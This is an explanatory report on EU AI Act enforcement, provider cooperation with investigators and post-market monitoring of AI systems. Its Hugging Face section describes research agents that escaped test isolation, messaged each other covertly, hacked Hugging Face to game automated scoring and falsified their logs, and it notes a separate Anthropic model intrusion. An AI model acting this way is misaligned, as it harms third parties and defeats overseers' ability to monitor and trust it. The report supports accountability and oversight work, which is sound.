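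If the AI Office opens an investigation, the company can offer commitments under Article 75b. The AI Office may make them binding and close the case. It may reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments or gave false information, or if the facts change. It must publish the company's name and the main content of the decision, so an outside researcher could test whether the company was keeping its commitments.

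Daily penalties put more pressure on a company that refuses to cooperate than a single fine does, because a single fine doesn't grow if the company keeps delaying. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, an average of €100 million a day, could owe up to €5 million for each day that it blocked an inspection or ignored a binding request, and up to €150 million after a month.

The procedural rules for these cases are still in draft. The Commission published them for comment on 12 October 2026 and planned to adopt them by the end of the year. Under the draft, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year period for imposing fines, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Only outside advisers would see the unredacted evidence.

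In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute broadly supports the draft, including its limits on access to the file. But it asks for better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information, and for equal treatment of the parties on time limits. The concern about informants is reasonable because, under the rules already adopted for models, anyone who volunteers a document accepts that the accused company's advisers may see it. A small firm that relies on a platform for most of its sales may prefer to stay silent.

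### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers over models took effect. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described two groups of questions in an interview with Euractiv that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or an AI system from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright.

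Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, but said the Commission hadn't sent the safety questions to every provider because it was already in close contact with some. According to Cornelißen, a spokesman later said much the same and wouldn't confirm whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request. The companies with the most capable models may therefore have avoided formal questions in August because they were already talking to the AI Office. That would be a sensible use of a small staff, but the Commission might not be able to fine these companies for wrong answers given outside a formal request, and theirs were the answers it most needed.

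Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, that phrase means that a company doesn't have to reply. Article 91 requires model providers to reply, but Euractiv reports that the Commission could fine a company for not answering only after sending a second request. The Commission doesn't appear to have published any replies or said how many companies answered.

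### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents during tests over the summer. An OpenAI agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three other organisations. On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on models that escape control.

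Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the first serious case on 14 October as an investigation of both companies. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient.

The scientific panel helped to write the questions, although the Commission has not said that the panel issued a formal alert. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists what it asked:

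- every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment
- whether any of these cases affected the EU
- what the companies had changed in their risk assessments, safety and security.

The Commission was right to ask for every case, because otherwise the companies would decide which ones it heard about. Uuk notes that the Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor.

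OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied to the Commission. In early December a spokesperson said that the Commission was assessing the replies and had so far "only sent requests for information". But people familiar with the matter reportedly told Bloomberg that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

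### Whether the Act covers tests inside a company

The companies could argue that the Act doesn't apply to the two incidents, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model before its release, and both incidents took place during tests. Several lawyers take this view, and it has strong support in the text. Legislators wanted to let companies experiment without meeting the duties for finished products.

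The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. The reference to development would have little effect if all laboratory activity were exempt.

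But a company becomes a provider under the Act only by placing a model on the market, so the Act's application depends largely on whether the escaped model had been released. If customers in the EU could already use it, the test did not take place before its release, and the exemption doesn't apply. If the company had never released it, the Commission would have to argue that the company's duties for its other models also cover this one. A new version of a model already on the market would fall between these two cases.

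The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of an AI system outside the laboratory to gather data on how well it works for its intended purpose. An agent that escapes a closed test and breaks into a real company has reached the real world, but nobody planned the escape as a trial, so it is hard to classify as such testing.

The same dispute could arise over models that a company uses only internally, such as an agent that writes code for its engineers. According to the Act's preamble, the duties for models shouldn't apply to purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A coding agent that stays within the company might qualify for this exemption, but the company could hardly claim it if the agent stole customers' data from another firm, since that would affect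 people's rights.

The Commission's case therefore seems reasonable for a model that was already on sale, but doubtful for one that was never released. If the courts agree, a developer could use its most capable model internally for months before these duties applied to it. A broader reading that covers internal models would prevent this, but it could require full risk assessments for thousands of small experiments. If the companies offer binding commitments first, the courts may never have to decide.

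### Checking the answers

When the Commission requests information, it receives the company's own account of what happened. In an open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, criticise how heavily the strictest duties depend on such accounts. Uuk reports that the signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and computing power use. They also want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

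In September the Commission's spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". It is less certain whether the Commission has the staff to prove such a case. Before its powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission can also draw on the scientific panel and on the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September.

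Testing a model today can show its capabilities, but not what an agent did in July or when managers learned of it. Investigators need the original logs and staff messages for that. Articles 88 to 94 don't mention searches of a company's offices or orders to keep records, although the AI Office has both powers over a chatbot on a large platform. The Office could demand the logs in a request for information, and during an evaluation it could ask to see the computers on which the model ran. Neither step would recover logs the company had already deleted as part of its normal routine.

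## What cooperation by a provider amounts to

A provider can answer every question a regulator asks and still leave the regulator unable to work out what went wrong. "Cooperation" covers at least five kinds of behaviour, and the AI Act sets different duties for each.

| Kind of cooperation | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteering information | Report serious incidents, and risks the provider discovers | Report serious incidents, if the model has systemic risk |
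| Answering requests | Supply documents and logs (Article 21) | Answer the Commission's requests (Article 91) |
| Preserving evidence | Keep documents for ten years and logs for at least six months, and don't disturb the evidence after a serious incident (Article 73(6)) | Keep the technical documentation up to date |
| Submitting to inspection | Open premises and data, and source code as a last resort (Article 74) | Give access for an evaluation (Article 92) |
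| Helping investigators understand | Cooperate while the causes of a serious incident are under investigation (Article 73(6)) | Cooperate "as necessary" with the Commission and national authorities (Article 53(3)) |

The duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest. Those for models already apply, and the Commission can enforce them.

The European Union's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities* requires an authority to give reasons for its request. The provider must then supply everything needed to show that its system meets the high-risk requirements, in an official EU language the authority can easily understand. It must also give the authority access to the system's automatic logs, but only those it controls. If a hospital stores the logs of a triage tool, the authority has to ask the hospital for them.

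After a provider reports a serious incident, Article 73(6) requires it to investigate without delay. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For example, a provider that suspects its March update caused the incident could test a copy of that version, but it should tell the authorities before retraining the only copy to see whether the fault goes away.

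Article 53(3) is a single sentence and doesn't define cooperation. A model company fined for being generally unhelpful could argue that it couldn't have known what the law required. The Commission would find it much easier to defend a fine for failing to answer a specific question.

### True answers that don't help

Suppose the authority investigating the triage tool asks whether the provider's tests of the March version showed lower accuracy for patients over 75. The provider had tested only two age groups, under 65 and 65 or over, and accuracy fell in the older group. The provider replies that it did not test patients over 75 separately. The reply is true, but the authority may conclude from it that the provider had no warning.

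Whether the provider broke the law depends partly on the wording of the question. Authorities can fine a provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and a court might well find this answer misleading, because the provider knew what the authority was trying to find out. The provider's lawyers would argue that it answered the question it was asked. That argument would be weaker if the provider had reported the long waits as a serious incident, because Article 73(6) would then require it to cooperate with the investigation as well as answer questions.

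Article 21 covers information needed "to demonstrate the conformity" of a system, which, read literally, excludes a test showing that the system is unsafe. An authority can avoid this problem by using its general power under the 2019 regulation on product checks to demand relevant documents.

The regulator can also ask better questions. It could request the results of every test of both versions, broken down by age and with the date each result reached management, and ask whether the provider knows of anything else that might explain the longer waits. A provider that still didn't mention the fall among patients over 65 would have given an incomplete answer. But a broad request might also produce 40,000 pages, and a provider that sends them all without saying which ones matter has answered fully without helping the regulator.

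### The Hugging Face incident

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 led to an unusually well-documented case of a provider cooperating with outside investigators. The company was measuring its models' hacking abilities with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It intended the AI agents to work separately and without free access to the internet, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets.

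Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

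In its technical report, OpenAI describes several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected server offline and preserved its storage. It resumed the tests two days later. Incident managers did not yet understand the importance of the agents' messages.

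A company can't volunteer what its managers don't know, so a duty to report incidents does little good unless warnings reach someone with the authority to act on them.

### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of misaligned AI, to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms in detail.

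The investigators were due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. After they raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

**Scope.** OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records that the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. They agreed on seven questions:

1. which models took part
2. what instructions the agents had
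3. what they did, and in what order
4. how they reasoned
5. whether they hid their actions
6. whether they worked together
7. whether the nature of the exercises contributed.

OpenAI had asked for the last one. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

**Money.** The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

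The outside reviewers received about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

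OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, but the investigators secured the right to describe the general scope and terms of their work. They state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased other passages.

Preserving evidence can conflict with helping investigators, as it did with the research model. Encrypting the model made it harder to steal or misuse and presumably kept it intact for later study, but investigators could not test whether it would behave the same way again. A sealed test environment might have met both needs, though it would have taken time to build.

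### What the investigators could establish

About 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents had received exercises that were impossible to solve as intended, and had looked for ways to cheat. The records suggest that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers, as early accounts said. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway.

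This finding matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack. The outside report also partly filled a gap that Forlini noticed in OpenAI's own report, which omitted the agents' instructions. According to the investigators, the agents were told to use only one intended method and warned that they would fail if they used another.

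To check how complete their records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim. Even if they had traced every message in it, agents missing from the records could still have written up to about 3% of the 63,000 messages that weren't files, or roughly 1,900.

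The investigators could also have missed tampering. Some agents had learned to make the record show a different command from the one they ran. The investigators found signs of this in about 7% of the records, always in small and obvious trials. They found no sign of anything more ambitious, but good enough tampering would leave none. Evidence may be unreliable even when a provider preserves it faithfully, if the system under investigation could change it first.

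Three people couldn't read all the material in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages, made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, one of the agents under study had disguised a malicious change as a harmless one, and the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that their assistants had deliberately misled them. Using a model from another developer would have been safer.

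The questions outside the agreed scope may be the most important for a regulator. The investigators can't say how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests after the June alert. OpenAI candidly admits in its report that some early signs could have led to a faster response, but the outside investigators did not examine that admission or see the report before publication.

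### How critics and defenders judged the terms

Critics thought the team was too small and the questions too narrow for such a serious incident. Some objected to the word "independent" because OpenAI could remove text and decide not to invite the investigators next time. One argued that the investigators should have withdrawn publicly when they learned that important events had happened outside the agreed period.

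The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and they write that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Readers can't tell which passages were affected, but few auditors disclose such pressure.

Defenders pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return and had given them much more data. OpenAI picked the first set, about 285 records, by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators described the limits of that set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records, which it chose with a simpler search for agents that had used the main board. This is close to the case of the provider that answers truthfully but narrowly. The first set answered the request, but the investigators needed the second to see what most of the agents had been doing.

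If the investigators had left, the public would have had only OpenAI's account, so they were probably right to stay. Their report is good evidence of how the agents behaved that week, but it can't support any conclusion, favourable or not, about how OpenAI's managers behaved.

### METR's proposals for later incidents

METR described a fuller kind of investigation the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. It wants companies to log incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it thoroughly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 such incidents at large AI companies.

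| What METR proposed | What the OpenAI investigation had |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved, to see whether the behaviour recurs | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete records of the incident, or the environments in which it happened | Records covering most of the relevant activity in one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, as the causes in training were out of scope |
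| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

For the deepest investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. This could come closer to proving a cause than any study of records, but it requires at least partly retraining the model, which is expensive for the largest ones. METR also accepts that a narrow first inquiry, which is what the OpenAI investigation was, can give the public basic facts sooner. Such an inquiry would be a poor substitute for a full investigation if no company ever agreed to one.

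### The case for compulsory access

The proposals depend on companies agreeing to them. The argument for giving someone a legal power to investigate runs roughly as follows:

1. After an incident, the provider holds most of the evidence, including the model, the logs and the staff who remember what happened.
2. A provider that controls access can limit an inquiry to the questions it minds least.
3. Outsiders often can't tell what the provider has left out.
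4. Investigators who need the provider's goodwill for their next case have a reason to go easy on it in this one.
5. A serious incident can harm people who never accepted the risk, so the provider should not decide alone how much they learn.
6. Someone other than the provider should therefore be able to set the questions and demand the evidence.

The Hugging Face case supports most of these premises, with some qualifications. Hugging Face, the victim, also had evidence. Its own analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. But its servers could not have shown why the agents acted. OpenAI did limit the questions, though perhaps to protect trade secrets or get a quick result rather than to avoid blame. The argument holds whatever the motive, because the public loses the same information.

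The fifth premise limits the conclusion, because it applies when agents break into another company but much less clearly when an experiment fails and harms nobody outside the laboratory. A power to investigate every failed experiment would also overwhelm investigators with trivial cases.

### Compulsion in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, is using compulsion to investigate AI companies. It confirmed the inquiry on 30 September 2026, having begun it before the Hugging Face incident. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the inquiry also covers METR.

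On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. They ask for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had also received demands for testimony (2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

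The FTC's request for marketing materials follows from its legal powers, whose scope is set by the law instead of the company. It can act against unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, so it can compare what a company told customers about safety with what its internal records show. It has less reason to ask how a training method made agents willing to cheat. The FTC can examine OpenAI's managers, which METR's investigators could not do, but it may never study the agents' behaviour as closely as METR did.

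### Objections to compulsion

Voluntary investigations can be faster than compulsory ones. METR and Redwood Research published their findings 36 days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, while the FTC first demanded documents 85 days after the disclosure. In September 2025 the FTC used a separate power to demand information for a study of AI chatbots, and such studies can take years (Claims Journal, 2025).

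But a legal power can work quickly. Air accident investigators can reach a crash site within hours, partly because they don't have to negotiate permission first. The FTC's demands took longer because it is gathering evidence for possible lawsuits, which requires more care than a first account of the facts. A voluntary inquiry is quick only if the company agrees, and if it refuses, there may be no inquiry.

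Compulsion also makes companies cautious. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). But eight states sued the company on the day the FTC issued its demands, so its lawyers will presumably check every answer for anything the states could use. An engineer who talked freely to METR in August might say much less under oath.

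Aviation offers a partial answer to this serious objection. In the United States, claimants can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, and the board investigates causes instead of assigning legal blame. A similar body for AI could compel access while giving engineers less reason to fear that candour would expose their employer to a lawsuit. Regulators and victims would still need a separate way to obtain the underlying facts, or a company could protect damaging evidence by giving it to the investigators first.

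Another objection is that governments may lack the skill to use what they obtain, or may misuse it. The lack of skill is easier to solve, because a public body can hold the legal power and appoint independent experts to do the technical work, as the Commission can when it evaluates a model.

Misuse of a company's records is harder to prevent. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi thinks the focus on Anthropic's executives appears to support this. The evidence is weak, since OpenAI received similar demands for documents and people at other companies must also testify. Still, the FTC's chair also helps to lead a presidential task force on AI, so a company could reasonably worry about who will see its records and how they will use them. Strict limits on sharing the records, enforceable in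 court, would reduce the danger.

Including METR raises a related problem. Companies give outside investigators confidential information partly because they expect it to stay private, so if the FTC can demand an investigator's notes, a company may show that investigator less next time. A law could protect the notes but let the FTC demand the original records from the company.

A sensible arrangement would rely on voluntary inquiries for the first few weeks, with a legal power ready if the provider refuses or sets terms that are too narrow. In either case, the provider should have to preserve evidence from the first day.

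### When a provider refuses

An auditor without legal powers can still respond to a refusal. A financial auditor who can't get enough evidence on an important point qualifies the opinion or declines to give one. An adverse opinion requires evidence that the accounts are wrong. AI auditors should keep the same distinction. A provider's refusal to share tests of its tool on older patients is a useful finding, but it doesn't establish that the tool fails those patients.

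How much a regulator can infer about a system from a provider's refusal depends on which other providers refuse. Suppose that 20% of providers have a serious fault to hide, that 60% of these refuse a certain request, and that 15% of the others refuse it to protect trade secrets. Each group's refusals then come to 12% of all providers, so a refusal raises the chance of a serious fault from 20% to 50%. This justifies investigating further but is not enough to conclude that the system has a serious fault. If every provider refused the same request, a refusal would leave the chance at 20%.

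The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give their private auditors access to relevant data and premises and to answer their questions. If the auditors can't check something, their report must explain why. The AI Act contains no equivalent duty towards a private auditor hired by a hospital or civil society group, so that auditor depends on the contract or the provider's goodwill.

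A provider that refuses to cooperate with a regulator can face a large fine. The limits on fines in Article 99 of the AI Act also apply to high-risk systems. They are 1% of turnover for a misleading answer and 3% for breaching the provider's main duties. An outright refusal seems to fall under the higher limit, because one of those duties is to show on request that the system complies. A provider could therefore risk a larger fine by refusing to answer than by misleading the authority.

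For a company with €2 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €20 million for a misleading answer and €60 million for breaking a main duty. Suppose the company has broken such a duty and would pay the full €60 million if it admitted this. If it misleads the authority and gets caught, it pays both fines, or €80 million. On fines alone, lying is cheaper on average unless the chance of getting caught exceeds 60/80, or 75%. Authorities must take cooperation into account when they set a fine. If honesty reduced the €60 million to €40 million, lying would be cheaper only if the chance of getting caught were below 50%. A discount for cooperation can therefore deter lying, but only if the authority has a realistic chance of discovering the truth without the provider's help.

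A provider can sometimes refuse a request without obstructing an investigation, for example by objecting that the request is disproportionate or that a document contains confidential legal advice. In *Orkem*, a 1989 competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand facts and documents from a company but couldn't force it to admit an infringement. The same principle would probably apply to AI investigations. The triage provider would have to hand over its test results by age group, but it could decline to answer "Why did you release a tool you knew to be unsafe?"

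In the United States, a company can't invoke the constitutional right against self-incrimination, but its executives can invoke it for themselves if their answers might expose them to criminal charges. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand for information, and the FTC needs a court order to enforce one.

A provider may also cooperate fully and still dispute the result. Before an EU market surveillance authority restricts a product, it must give the company at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent. The triage provider might use that time to argue that the hospital had too few doctors that autumn. If it supplies the supporting data, the authority can check the claim against waiting times at other hospitals.

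## How providers monitor systems in use

The triage provider can show a regulator the waiting times at other hospitals only if it has been collecting them. With good post-market monitoring, the provider might have learned within weeks of the March update that older patients were waiting longer, instead of hearing it from nurses in October.

### From indicator to correction

Monitoring the triage tool could involve seven steps:

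1. Choose indicators. The provider decides what to count, such as urgent patients whom the tool ranked too low, suggestions that nurses overruled, and blood pressure readings that failed to arrive. It counts each one separately for older patients.
2. Set a baseline. It records the normal value of each indicator at each hospital, over a period long enough to include a busy winter.
3. Collect logs and outcomes. For each patient, the log holds what the tool received, what it proposed, which version was running and what the nurse decided. The hospital adds what the doctors later found.
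4. Set alarm thresholds. The provider decides in advance how far an indicator may move before someone has to act.
5. Investigate. Staff look for the cause, which may be the model, the data feed, the way nurses use the tool or a shortage of doctors.
6. Correct. The provider repairs the fault, goes back to the earlier version or tells hospitals to stop using the tool for some patients.
7. Check the correction. It watches the same indicators afterwards, along with any others that the repair could have made worse.

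*High Time for Pathology AI*, a paper on using AI in pathology departments, recommends one threshold for a warning and another for stopping the system. It also advises departments to find the cause of a problem before they retrain a model. This is good advice because if a blood pressure feed is broken, for example, retraining would only adjust the model to missing readings. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) adds that retraining too often can destabilise a model, while retraining too rarely leaves it out of date.

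Investigators need staff to talk openly about mistakes. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that hospitals review AI errors and near misses in blameless meetings of people from several professions, as many already do for unexpected deaths. No log would show that a nurse accepted a bad suggestion without looking at the patient, but the nurse is more likely to admit it in such a meeting than in a disciplinary interview.

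### Changes in the data and changes in what the data mean

An AI system's performance can decline even when no one changes the system. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) distinguish two causes in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. One is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. The other is concept drift, in which that relationship changes.

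Suppose the triage tool errs for 1% of patients under 65 and 5% of older patients. If a quarter of the patients are older, the overall error rate is 2%. If a retirement village opens nearby and the share of older patients rises to half, the overall rate becomes 3%, even though the rate for each age group hasn't changed. This change in the mix of patients is called covariate shift, and the provider can detect it from patients' ages alone.

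Suppose that many older patients start taking a drug that keeps the heart rate low even during severe bleeding. A normal heart rate would no longer be reassuring for these patients, which is an example of concept drift. The readings may still look ordinary, so the provider would have to compare the tool's suggestions with what the doctors found to detect the drift.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that providers should test separately for changes in the data and for loss of performance. Data can change harmlessly, as when a hospital starts treating more patients of a kind the tool handles well. A provider that treated every change as a fault would spend much of its time on false alarms.

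### Why true outcomes arrive late or never

To count errors, a provider has to know the right answers. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. An employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. In an emergency department, a correct ranking can look like an error. If the tool ranks a patient as urgent and a doctor treats him at once, he may recover so well that his record suggests he was never in danger. A patient ranked too low may go home and end up in another hospital.

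Monitoring is harder when AI works alone. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses systems that clear normal X-rays without a radiologist, so there is no human reading to compare with the system's. The paper suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared X-rays. If one in 200 of them showed disease, radiologists would need to read about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 50 a week, that would take 12 weeks.

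An employer could do something similar by interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants whom its hiring tool ranked low. This takes recruiters' time, but otherwise the employer learns only about the applicants the tool ranked high.

Until outcomes are known, providers can monitor substitutes for them. *TRIAGE*, a paper on assessing clinical AI, suggests tracking the distribution of predicted risks, the model's confidence and input statistics, with periodic checks on data from new patients. These substitutes are available immediately, but they can miss concept drift completely. In the heart drug example, both the inputs and the suggestions could look normal while patients bled.

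### What an alarm can catch

Suppose a system errs in 2% of cases and staff check 500 cases a week against the true outcome. They expect ten errors, but chance alone will produce more in some weeks, so the provider sets the alarm at 20. If staff check 2,000 cases, they expect 40 errors, and an alarm at 59 gives about the same rate of false alarms. The table shows the probability that each alarm goes off in a given week, assuming errors occur independently.

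| Cases checked per week | Alarm at | Error rate still 2% | Error rate rises to 3% | Error rate doubles to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 errors | 0.3% | 12% | 53% |
| 2,000 | 59 errors | 0.3% | 57% | Over 99% |

With 500 cases, the alarm misses a doubled error rate in nearly half of all weeks. But if the fault persists, the chance of missing it four weeks in a row is only about 5%. A monitor this small may be good enough for a tool that sorts invoices, but four weeks is a long time for a fault to go undetected in an emergency department. The provider could lower the threshold to catch faults sooner, but this would cause more false alarms.

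A weekly count also wastes information because it resets every Monday. A cumulative sum chart keeps a running score. To detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%, the chart adds ln(0.04/0.02), or about 0.69, for each error and subtracts ln(0.98/0.96), or about 0.02, for each correct case. The score can't fall below zero. At the normal error rate, 500 cases lower the score by about 3 on average, so it stays near zero. At the doubled rate, they raise it by about 4 on average, so increases over several weeks can trigger an alarm even if no single week would.

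A serious fault in a small group can also have little effect on the overall count. Suppose 50 of the 500 cases are older patients and their error rate triples from 2% to 6%. The expected total rises only from 10 errors to 12, and the alarm at 20 goes off in about 2% of weeks. A separate alarm at five errors among older patients would have the same false alarm rate and go off in about 18% of weeks. It would still miss the fault in most weeks, so the provider should also add up the results for small groups over several months.

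When each indicator has its own alarm, adding indicators produces more false alarms. A provider with 50 independent indicators, each with a 0.3% chance of a false alarm per week, would get a false alarm about every seven weeks. Staff who investigate several alarms and find nothing may start to ignore them.

### What Article 72 requires

Article 72 of the EU AI Act will make monitoring compulsory for providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The article, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so simply waiting for complaints would not comply. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the high-risk requirements.

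Monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. This analysis could catch the problem in Schnurr's hospital example, where one vendor's improved risk estimates disrupted another vendor's ward alarms.

The provider needs a written monitoring plan. The plan is part of the technical documentation, so a market surveillance authority can demand it and a notified body can read it before certification. Providers that already have a monitoring plan under certain product laws, such as those for medical devices, can add the AI Act's elements to it if the protection is equivalent. Some banks and insurers have the same option.

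Under Article 72, deployers may provide data, but the article itself doesn't oblige them to. The triage provider therefore needs a contract that entitles it to data on each hospital's outcomes, in a form that respects patients' privacy. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes dividing the work into technical monitoring (such as error rates and changes in the inputs), clinical monitoring (such as late diagnoses and how often doctors overrule the system) and organisational monitoring (such as staff training and use outside the instructions). Providers and hospitals would agree in the purchase contract who does what, since each might otherwise assume that the other was doing the monitoring.

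The duty to monitor systems in use doesn't cover sensitive operational data held by police forces. This protects investigations, but the provider of a face recognition system may never learn that the system's mistakes led to wrongful arrests.

### Guidance instead of a binding template

The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan, with a list of its contents, by 2 February 2026. The 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance, due by 2 September 2027. The guidance must still include a template, but providers won't have to use it.

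The change has some clear advantages. A lift controller and a hiring tool fail in different ways, and a single compulsory form might make both providers supply useless information. The Commission can revise guidance without the formal procedure that a binding act requires, which is useful while monitoring methods are still improving. A small company that already has a sensible plan won't have to rewrite it to fit an official layout.

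A binding list would have given regulators a simple test. If the list required separate error counts for different groups and a plan lacked them, the provider would have broken the rule. Without one, the authority has to argue that the plan was inadequate for that system, and authorities in 27 countries may reach different conclusions. Plans in different formats are also harder to compare.

The amendment probably matters least for medical devices, since a notified body can object to a weak plan before the device goes on sale. It matters more for hiring and credit-scoring tools, whose providers certify themselves. The Commission could recover some of what the Act has lost by recommending that providers explain any departure from the template.

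The guidance is due three months before the rules for the listed uses begin, whereas the binding template was due six months before their original start. A provider that wants a full year of baseline data will have to start collecting it long before it sees the guidance.

### Monitoring general-purpose models

Article 72 doesn't apply to general-purpose models. Providers of the most advanced ones already have to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can enforce this. Under the Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories should monitor a model after release by gathering information on what it can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. They use this to judge whether the risk is still acceptable and whether their report to the AI Office needs updating.

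The Code gives 11 examples of monitoring methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Signatories must take these examples into account but don't have to use them all. Searches outside the company are particularly important for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer never sees the conversations.

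Another example in the Code is monitoring relevant aspects of a model that outsiders can't see, such as its hidden reasoning. Signatories that sell products built on their own model must monitor the model in those products too.

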